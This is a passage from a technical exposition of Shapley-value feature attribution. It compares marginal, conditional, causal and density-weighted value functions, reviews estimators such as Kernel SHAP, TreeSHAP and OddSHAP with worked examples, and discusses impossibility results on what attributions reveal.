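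Their other main objection is that the marginal version combines values from different cases, which can create impossible inputs. In the copy example, it uses the model's output at (1, 0), an input that never occurs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that in census data it can produce a person who has never married and whose relationship status is "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, of which the third is always the product of the other two. Almost every combination breaks that rule, so the model has to extrapolate to a region where it has learned little. A model can behave differently on such artificial inputs than on real ones, and this can distort the attributions.

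Frye and colleagues tested how often this leads to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features got the five highest attributions. With very little noise, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong, and with more noise, two thirds were. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

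Splicing caused this because when an absent feature takes its value from a point of the other kind, the spliced point looks like an outlier even if the original features are normal, and the detector flags it. The detector really does respond to these splices, so one could defend the marginal version as a description of the detector. But someone who asks why a point is unusual wants to know which of its features are out of line, and the marginal version often got that wrong here.

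The conditional version also has a useful meaning when the model is very good. If the model's output is the true probability of an outcome given all the features, the value of a coalition is the true probability given only the features in it. The attribution then describes how informative each feature is and no longer depends on the model. Frye and colleagues checked this on a drug-use survey, using a random forest that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used its accuracy as the value of that coalition. The resulting importances closely matched the average conditional attributions for the original forest, but not the marginal ones.

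Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, but a biologist who trains a model on gene activity usually cares about the genes. To imitate the biologist's problem, they used real measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal attributions.

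However, when they replaced the sparse model with one that spreads its weight over correlated genes, the marginal version did about as well as the conditional version had on the sparse model. Fitting the new model took seconds, while estimating the conditional version had taken six hours on a laptop. This weakens the case for conditional attributions as a tool of discovery, at least for linear models, since a scientist who doesn't care about a particular model can choose another.

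### Adding a redundant feature

Under the conditional version, the attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the table in the copy example contained a third identical column, each of the three would get 1/6. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy can also change the attributions of features unrelated to it.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if *A* and *B* are both 1, and 0 otherwise, where each is a fair coin toss. At the input (1, 1), the base value is 1/4 and the prediction is 1, so *A* and *B* get 3/8 each. If we add a column *C* that always equals *B*, the model doesn't change, but the attribution is now split among three features. *B* and *C* get 1/6 each, and *A* gets 5/12. *A*'s share rises from 9/24 to 10/24, while the combined share of *B* and its copy falls from 9/24 to 8/24.

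This happens because *A* now joins after at least one of the twins in two thirds of the orders instead of half, and it contributes more once *B* is known. Kumar and colleagues imagine that *B* is a sensitive feature and *C* a harmless-looking one that always matches it. Two audits of the same model could then report different attributions for *B* only because one of them included *C*. In the marginal version, a column that the model ignores gets zero and doesn't change the other attributions.

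Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The conditional version requires a second model of how the features relate, and the marginal version requires the original model to make predictions for combinations of feature values that don't exist.

### What Kernel SHAP computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the same paper, computes something else. The conditional expectation is hard to calculate, so they simplified it in two steps:

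$$E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\;\approx\;E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\;\approx\;f\big(x_S,E[X_{\bar S}]\big)$$

The first step is to assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional version into the marginal one. The optional second step is to assume that the model is linear, so that the absent features can be replaced with their averages, which is the same as using a single baseline. For the copied feature, SHAP's definition gives 0.25 and 0.25, but Kernel SHAP gives 0.5 and 0.

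Researchers disagree about whether to change the definition or the estimator. Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal version is the right one and that Lundberg and Lee reached it by accident. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, but many still work on such estimates. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

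SHAP's method for tree models has added to the confusion. One version estimates the conditional expectation from the number of training cases that reached each leaf, and Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional. But in the LSD experiment, Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal attributions. A reader who sees only the words "SHAP values" therefore can't tell whether the values are conditional or marginal.

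### Causal and asymmetric versions

Both sides of the dispute leave out what causes what in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring this in by changing the value function to

$$v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Janzing and colleagues use it for setting an input to the algorithm, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues use it for setting a feature in the real world, which may change other features.

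One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. They compare two days at 13°C, one in winter and one in autumn. Suppose, for illustration, that the temperature averages 11°C over the year, 3°C in winter and 14°C in autumn, and that the model adds 10 rentals for every degree above the yearly average. It then predicts 20 more rentals than usual on both days.

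| Version | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Causal, all orders | −40 | +60 | +15 | +5 |
| Causal, season always first | −80 | +100 | +30 | −10 |

The marginal version gives both days the same explanation. Heskes and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The last row matches the way many people would describe the winter day: the season would have reduced rentals by 80, but the unusual warmth added 100.

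In this example, the conditional version gives the same numbers as the causal one because the season influences the temperature. The two versions differ when the influence runs the other way, as with a model that predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores the temperature. The conditional version gives the temperature some credit because a warm day suggests that it is summer, but the causal version gives it none because warming up a day does not change the season.

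The table's last row also drops the symmetry axiom, as Frye, Rowat and Feige had proposed. They combined the conditional value function with orders in which causes join before their effects, and tested this on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. When age, sex, race and native country always joined before the other eight features, sex went from a fairly small attribution to the largest. Marital status, occupation and working hours carry much of the information about a person's sex, so the ordinary calculation splits the credit for that information between them and sex.

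Heskes and colleagues see a drawback in restricting the orders in which inputs are added. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1, knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output. The second input added therefore gets the full 1/2, and each input averages 1/4 over both orders. If an analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the attributions become 0 and 1/2, even if the causal link between the inputs has zero strength.

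In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both approaches. If causes must join the coalition before their effects, a cause can never get credit for working together with its effects. If causes can join later, the calculation can set an effect to its observed value without the cause that helped produce it. Their method assigns credit to the arrows in a causal diagram instead of the features, and they prove that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential.

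All these methods need causal knowledge that the data alone seldom provide. Sun and colleagues' method requires a complete causal diagram. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, accepts a partial ordering of groups of features, but for causal Shapley values the user also has to state whether hidden common causes affect each group. If the user is wrong about the causes, the attributions will be wrong too.

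### Axioms for the value function

Some researchers have tried to choose a value function the way Shapley chose a division, by listing requirements and proving that only one option meets them. Sundararajan and Najmi state their axioms in terms of the model instead of the game. They add two requirements to the familiar ones. Changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution, and if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it must not lower its attribution. Given some further technical conditions, only the single-baseline version satisfies all the axioms.

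If we replace the second addition with the requirement that features share credit in proportion to their values whenever the model depends only on their sum, the unique answer is integrated gradients. This method adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and an input of (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, while the single-baseline Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Under both theorems, the user still has to choose the baseline.

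Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, wanted a value function that respects both the model and the data. Their axioms treat the two alike, so that a feature counts as irrelevant only if neither the model nor the distribution of the data depends on it. They also limit how far the value can move when the model changes only where data are rare. The one function that qualifies is the model's output multiplied by the density *p* of the data at that point:

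$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Impossible combinations of feature values have a density of zero, so the model's output on them doesn't affect the attributions. However, the attributions no longer add up to the prediction minus a base value. With the copied feature and a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/4, and the total of 1/2 is the model's output of 1 multiplied by the probability of the input. A loan applicant who wanted to know which features lowered her score would get an answer that also depended on how common applicants like her are.

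Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, also seek a compromise. They criticize the marginal version for using unrealistic inputs and the conditional version for depending too heavily on the data. They still set features by hand, but evaluate the model only on inputs within the data manifold.

*Beyond Shapley Values* recommends judging a value function by whether its attributions follow the model's formula. For the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with correlated features, the conditional expectation gives attributions with extra terms that depend on the correlation. A recent alternative removes these terms and gives each feature its own term plus half of the product. A single baseline that sets both features to their average of zero gives the same split, so the example does not show that we need the more complicated method.

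### Filling in the missing parts of an image

For images, choosing a value function means choosing what replaces the absent pixels or regions. Common options are black, an average colour, a blurred copy of the image, and new content from a generative model. Each option can miss different regions, because a region gets no credit if its replacement looks the same as the original.

| Filling | What replaces an absent region | Which regions tend to get too little credit |
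|---|---|---|
| Black | Black pixels | Dark ones, such as the fur of a black cat |
| Average | The average of neighbouring pixels, or of the whole data set | Ones close to that average, such as a patch of plain sky |
| Blurred | A smoothed version of the same region | Ones with little fine detail, since blurring keeps their colour and rough shape |
| Generated | Plausible content that fits the visible parts | Ones that the visible parts already give away |

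Black, average and blurred fillings are all single baselines, and all produce artificial inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that with a black baseline, the Shapley calculation runs the model on mixtures of black and real pixels. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a classifier tends to label pictures with many scattered black pixels "dog", this tendency will affect the explanation of any picture of a dog. LIME, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, fills each region with the average of its neighbours. This avoids the black pixels but still removes texture and edges. A blur keeps the picture more natural, but it may leave enough of an object for the model to recognise, so that the object isn't really absent.

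Frye and colleagues tested two ways to approximate the conditional version on handwritten digits. One was a generative model that filled in the hidden part of a digit. The other was a surrogate, a second network that learned to predict the classifier's output directly from a partly hidden digit. They compared both with splices, which filled in the hidden pixels from other random digits. They scored each method by the mean squared error between its estimate for a partly hidden digit and the classifier's output for the whole digit. The error was 0.045 for splices, 0.026 for the generative model and 0.012 for the surrogate. This measure favours the conditional version by design, because the conditional expectation minimizes it. The scores therefore show how well each method approximates the conditional version, but not whether that version is the right one to use.

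The splices also produced maps with faint credit spread over the whole area, while the conditional maps clearly showed the strokes of the digit. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, and a person would probably agree that the strokes are what matters. But any two networks that give the same outputs for real digits have the same conditional map, even if they work differently inside or respond differently to unnatural images. The strokes in the map may therefore reflect handwritten digits in general more than this particular network.

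Yeh and colleagues compared attribution maps from a single baseline, a surrogate and their own density-weighted version on photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. All three maps concentrated on the main object, but the density-weighted one picked out a smaller part of it, such as an alligator's head instead of the whole animal. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from 50 images and tracked the model's output, a test that itself creates artificial images. On average, the output stayed lowest with the single-baseline ranking (0.504, against 0.549 for the density-weighted version and 0.556 for the surrogate). When they tracked the output multiplied by the density instead, the density-weighted version did best (0.207, against 0.270 for the single baseline and 0.348 for the surrogate). The single-baseline and density-weighted versions each did best on the quantity it divides among the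 pixels, so the ranking of the methods depended on what the test measured.

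## How the values are estimated

A model with 20 features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions, and the exact formula uses all of their values. If each value is an average over 100 background cases, explaining a single prediction takes about 105 million runs of the model. An image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ coalitions.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Shapley values can sometimes be computed without evaluating every coalition. For a linear model, as we saw, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. Both are easy for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. For logistic regression and for neural networks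 with sigmoid units, both are #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method. The result for logistic regression applies to the predicted probability. On the log-odds scale the model is linear, so the calculation is easy.

The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on the value function. With the conditional version, the problem can be NP-hard even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that for decision trees, the single-baseline and marginal versions take polynomial time, while the conditional version is NP-hard when the distribution comes from a data set. For several kinds of neural network, even the single-baseline version is hard. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) finds that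 for binarized networks, the calculation becomes tractable if the width is fixed, but stays hard if only the depth is fixed.

It is NP-hard even to guarantee an estimate within a given percentage of the true Shapley value, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024). Practical estimators have weaker guarantees on their error.

### Sampling the orders of arrival

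The simplest estimator follows the definition but uses only some of the orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time in that order, and record how much each one changes the value.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each feature.

Castro, Gómez and Tejada described permutation sampling in 2009. It estimates Shapley values by averaging each feature's marginal contribution over random orders of the features. Each order of *n* features requires *n* + 1 coalition values, so 1,000 orders of 20 features require about 21,000 values, compared with about a million for the exact calculation.

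The estimates converge slowly. In the three men's prize game, A adds either 5 or 1, with equal probability, so his contribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The typical error is 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400. An easy improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. The two orders together split any two-feature interaction equally, so only interactions among three or more features leave any error. For the sickness score, one pair gives the exact answer.

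Another method replaces orders with arrival times. Suppose each feature arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. If feature *i* arrives at time *q*, each of the others is already there with probability *q*. With $S_q$ for the random coalition that *i* finds on arrival,

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 E\Big[v\big(S_q\cup\{i\}\big)-v(S_q)\Big]\,dq$$

In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) raise *q*, the probability that each feature joins a coalition, from 0 to 1 in steps and test a few random coalitions at each step. On two data sets, their estimates for small neural networks varied less than those from permutation sampling. Their method approximates the Shapley value as an integral over *q*, and the same integral later led to faster methods for trees.

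### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a linear regression. Each coalition is one data point. The regression predicts its value by adding a number for each feature present to the base value, and it chooses those numbers to minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight π is the Shapley kernel. For four features it works out as follows:

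| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weight is infinite and the regression must fit them exactly. Fitting the empty coalition sets φ₀ to the base value, and fitting the full coalition makes the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction, as efficiency requires. Lundberg and Lee note that software can avoid infinite weights by using these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns.

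To see why this kernel produces Shapley values, take the best fit and shift a little credit from feature *k* to feature *i*. The total stays the same, and so does the fit for every coalition that contains both features or neither. Only coalitions with exactly one of them matter, and at the best fit their weighted errors must balance. The total kernel weight of the coalitions with *i* but not *k* is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the balance condition gives

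$$\phi_i-\phi_k=\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,k\}}\pi\big(T\cup\{i\}\big)\Big(v\big(T\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(T\cup\{k\}\big)\Big)$$

Substituting the kernel turns the factor in front of each difference into |*T*|!(*n* − |*T*| − 2)!/(*n* − 1)!. Subtracting the Shapley formula for *k* from the one for *i* gives the same expression. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same total, so they are equal.

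This holds even when the regression fits badly. In the prize game, the coefficients 3, 2 and 0 give fitted values that are off by $2 for four of the six intermediate coalitions. For example, A alone earns $5 but has a fitted value of $3.

The full regression still needs every coalition, so Kernel SHAP fits a sample of them. A small sample can give misleading values. If it contains only A alone and B alone, the best fit gives A $5, B $4 and C −$4. These values add up to the prize, but C's is negative even though C never affects the prize. Adding the complementary coalitions, B with C and A with C, changes the fit to $3 for A, $2 for B and $0 for C.

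Researchers had long known that paired sampling, which draws each coalition together with its complement, works well. In an experiment on predicting income from census data, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that Kernel SHAP's error came mainly from random variation and that pairing reduced it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any game is the sum of an even part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an odd part, which gives them opposite values. In the even part, a feature's contribution to one coalition cancels its contribution to another of equal weight, so its Shapley value is zero. Pairing lets the regression separate the two parts, so the even part doesn't disturb the estimates.

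Musco and Witter changed Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of one feature about 25 times as often as coalitions of 50. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws every size equally often, which matches how much each coalition matters to the regression. They prove that for *n* features, a number of evaluations roughly proportional to *n* log *n* is enough for a nearly optimal fit. In their experiments, the error was about 50% lower than with the optimized Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library.

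### Using the structure of a tree

TreeSHAP computes its values exactly, without sampling. By additivity, it can treat each leaf of a decision tree as a separate game and add up the results. Only the features on the path to a leaf matter in that leaf's game. A coalition's value is the leaf's output multiplied by a factor for each split on the path. If the split's feature is present, the factor is 1 when the input follows the path and 0 when it leaves it. If the feature is absent, TreeSHAP's best-known version uses the fraction of training cases at that split that followed the path.

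Suppose a tree splits on age and then income, and gives a risk score of 12 to people under 30 with a low income and 0 to everyone else. Half of the training cases are under 30, and a third of those have a low income, so the base value is 12 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 2. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the estimated score is 4 if we know only her age and 6 if we know only her income. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which we could learn them gives 4 for age and 6 for income.

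TreeSHAP avoids listing the coalitions, which would again take too long when a path has many features. Because the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, it keeps one running total per size as it moves down the tree. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to *TLD*², for *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and a depth of *D*. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a later version that takes time proportional to *LD* for each tree.

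Shapley values can also be computed from the integral over arrival times. In the example, if income is present with probability *q*, age adds 2 + 4*q* on average, and the average of that over all *q* is 4. For longer paths, the expression is a polynomial of higher degree. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Yu, 2026) integrates it by evaluating it at eight fixed points, which in practice was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision. On 12 benchmarks, this was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) extends the method to other models whose games have this product form, including some survival models.

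Exact arithmetic doesn't make TreeSHAP an exact method for the conditional version. Suppose that nobody aged 30 or over in the example has a low income. Anyone with a low income must then be under 30, so the conditional value of knowing only income is 12, but TreeSHAP still uses 6. The marginal version differs from both:

| Value function | Nothing known | Age known | Income known | Both known | Credit to age | Credit to income |
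|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, from training counts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| Marginal | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 7 |

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that no correction can make TreeSHAP compute the conditional version exactly in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems can also be solved in polynomial time. A different form of TreeSHAP computes the marginal version exactly, relative to a set of background cases.

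### Passing values back through a network

Deep SHAP applies a similar strategy to neural networks. It computes Shapley values for the inputs to each small component, then divides each value by the difference between that input and its reference value. The resulting multiplier measures credit per unit of change. Deep SHAP multiplies these together backwards through the network, as the chain rule does with derivatives, then multiplies the result for each feature by that feature's difference from its reference value.

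Deep SHAP is fast but only approximate, and more computing time doesn't make it more accurate. Suppose three men each score 1 and the prize is the highest score. Each should get 1/3. A network might take the larger of the first two scores and then compare it with the third. Deep SHAP splits the credit equally at that last comparison, so the third man gets 1/2 and the first two get 1/4 each. The attributions therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, even though the output doesn't.

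### Training a second network

An alternative is to train another network to predict the attributions. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) did this in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* for image classifiers that process a picture as 196 patches. Kernel SHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for these classifiers. The researchers hid patches by making the classifier ignore them, and fine-tuned a copy of the classifier to handle incomplete images.

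Their explainer network takes an image and outputs the estimated attributions in a single pass. It needs no correct Shapley values for training. Instead, Covert and colleagues show it random coalitions from many images and minimize the same weighted error as in Kernel SHAP. They prove that the average distance from the true values is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that the exact Shapley values would achieve, and $H_{n-1}$ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1), or about 5.9 for 196 patches. The bound shows that training pushes in the right direction. It doesn't tell a user how wrong a given explanation is, since it concerns an average over images and nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ for a large model.

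### Estimators from 2026

The newest general-purpose methods try to learn more from each evaluation. OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, tests coalitions in pairs and fits boosted trees to the results to find the strongest interactions. It then runs a regression that includes those interactions but leaves out the even part of the game. With about 100 evaluations per feature, the mean squared errors were:

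| Method | Film review, 14 tokens | Image, 16 regions | Health survey, 79 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

The columns have different output scales, so values can only be compared within a column. RegressionMSR, which also fits boosted trees and then corrects their errors, did slightly better than OddSHAP on the two small inputs, but OddSHAP did better on inputs with more features.

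All these methods choose their coalitions without using the values already observed. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the game to pick the coalition that should reveal most about the Shapley values. This saves evaluations, but choosing each coalition is slow, and one run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts the extra computation by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with about the same accuracy, partly by modelling only the odd part of the game.

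In tests on games with 13 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Choosing the coalitions took less than a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations and about 15 minutes for 8,192 in the larger games, so the method is most useful when the model is slow. When each evaluation took 0.1 seconds, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every non-adaptive competitor given the same total time, but at 0.01 seconds OddSHAP was faster.

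These results are weak evidence about long prompts to large language models. OddSHAP's only language test used review excerpts of 14 tokens (words or parts of words) and DistilBERT, a small model. The language game in the ShapleyOG benchmark also had 14 players. Fourteen tokens form 16,384 coalitions, so researchers can compute the exact values and compare estimates against them. This is often impossible for larger inputs to models without a convenient structure. In one test with 50 players, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) replaced the true values with an estimate made from 200,000 evaluations, so the error it measured was the distance to a better estimate.

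### Which axioms survive

An estimate can break axioms that the exact Shapley values satisfy:

| Method | Adds up to the right total | Gives a dummy exactly zero | Treats interchangeable features equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Yes | Yes | On average |
| Kernel SHAP with a sample | Yes | Approximately | Approximately |
| TreeSHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | Yes | Not always | Not always |
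| Trained explainer | Yes, after adjustment | Approximately | Approximately |
| OddSHAP | Yes | Approximately | Approximately |

Permutation sampling satisfies efficiency because the changes along each order add up to the full difference. Kernel SHAP and OddSHAP impose the total as a constraint, and Covert and colleagues adjust their network's outputs to match it. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, as the split of 5, 4 and −4 illustrates.

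Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP preserve additivity if we use the same sample for both models and for their sum. OddSHAP and ShapleyOG generally do not, because they use the observed values to decide which interactions to include or which coalitions to test.

All the errors above are relative to a chosen value function. Musco and Witter state that their guarantees apply to whichever value function the analyst fixes. With the conditional version, the coalition values are also estimates, which adds a second source of error. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, train a network to learn how absent features depend on present ones and average the model's output over values drawn from that network. If the network has learned the wrong dependence, testing more coalitions gives a more precise estimate of the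 Shapley values for the wrong value function.

Shapley values depend on the choice of game even when they are computed exactly. In the risk score example, age gets 4, 1 or 3 of the 10 points, depending on the game.

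## What can and cannot be inferred from a Shapley value

Shapley values computed exactly for a chosen value function add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, by efficiency. Readers usually want to infer more than this, but even exact values may not justify it. If a rejected loan applicant's income has a large negative value, a slightly higher income would not necessarily have helped her. A feature with a value of zero may still have played a part, and the bank's model may rely most on a different feature after retraining. Counterexamples small enough to check by hand show how each inference can fail.

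### The effect of changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what can be inferred from attributions about how a model would respond to a small change in one feature. It treats the inference as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attributions and chooses between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature near the input or that it falls. Her rule for choosing may be partly random. The rule's specificity is the probability that she chooses the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she chooses the second when that is true. Each is the lowest such probability over all models that fit the true hypothesis.

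The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that it would get in its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. For any such method, and any rule for reading its attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

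A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin reaches this limit, scoring 1/2 on both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about the consequences of having them.

An example with one feature shows why it holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1, so by completeness the attribution is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each model below is linear between the points shown and keeps its last slope beyond 1.

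| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, *f*(*x*) = *x* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Peaked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Dipped | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 |

The straight and peaked models get the same attribution, but raising the feature a little increases the straight model's output and lowers the peaked model's. A user who sees an attribution of 1 has to say whether the output "rises" or "falls" without knowing which model she has. If she answers "rises" with probability *p*, she is right about the straight model with probability *p* and about the peaked one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two always add up to 1. Conversely, the dipped model behaves exactly like the straight one near the input but gets an attribution of the opposite sign.

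The general proof uses the same trick. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input, then tilt the function farther away until its average over the baseline produces whatever attribution they want. For this to work, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, though a single training example there is enough. The class of models must also be flexible enough to include the tilted functions. Reasonably large ReLU networks are, because they can represent any piecewise linear function. Each function in the proof is a sum of single-feature functions, so the problem doesn't come from interactions. The proof covers the marginal version, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional one but leave it to future work.

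Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages, because a worst case needs only one pair of models, and most models might not have the problem. For example, in models of the form *ax*² − *x*, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, the slope at an input of 1 is 2*a* − 1. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1/2, the attribution is *a*/2 − 1. The signs differ whenever *a* lies between 1/2 and 2, which happens 29% of the time. They prove that for a family of similar polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

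They also ran experiments on eight data sets, five of them tables (such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone) and three of them small images. For each data set they trained ten neural networks and drew 20 test examples. To find the right answer for a feature, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it and, as a separate task, whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient (the model's slope at the input), a smoothed gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on the images every method was close to guessing.

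The results for the first task support the theorem less strongly than they appear to. The theorem covers every rule for reading attributions, but the experiment tested only one, which predicts a rise when the attribution exceeds some threshold. That rule can fail even for a linear model, where a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with a positive coefficient therefore gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. If values fall evenly on both sides of the average, the rule does no better than chance, although dividing the attribution by that difference would recover the coefficient exactly. The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation, since a baseline of average values generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values, which no feature can fall below. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues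 chose the rule because published work uses attributions this way, so the experiment is a fair warning about that practice.

They propose changing the feature and running the model again instead. In the example, one extra run at 1.1 distinguishes the straight model from the peaked one. In the experiments, getting the right answer for one feature took 20 runs, while each SHAP explanation of a table row took about 50,000 (500 coalitions, each averaged over 100 background cases).

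Direct testing can guarantee a high chance of detecting a change if we know how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether it ever rises by 0.01 as the feature increases by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must be above its starting level over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, which is a fifth of the range. Eleven random trials have over a 90% chance of hitting that stretch at least once, and a model that ignores the feature will never cause a false alarm. Testing many features together is much harder. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a change of this size in ten pixels of a watermark, and far more if the change occurs only in one corner of the range.

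The attribution of 1 is still correct, because moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output of both the straight and the peaked model by 1. An applicant can therefore use it to understand why she scored lower than a reference person, but finding out whether a slightly higher income would help her requires running the bank's model with that income.

### Features with a value of zero

In a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an inference that their theorem undermines. Their proof requires a feature with a continuous range, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, but a Shapley value of zero can mislead for on-off features too.

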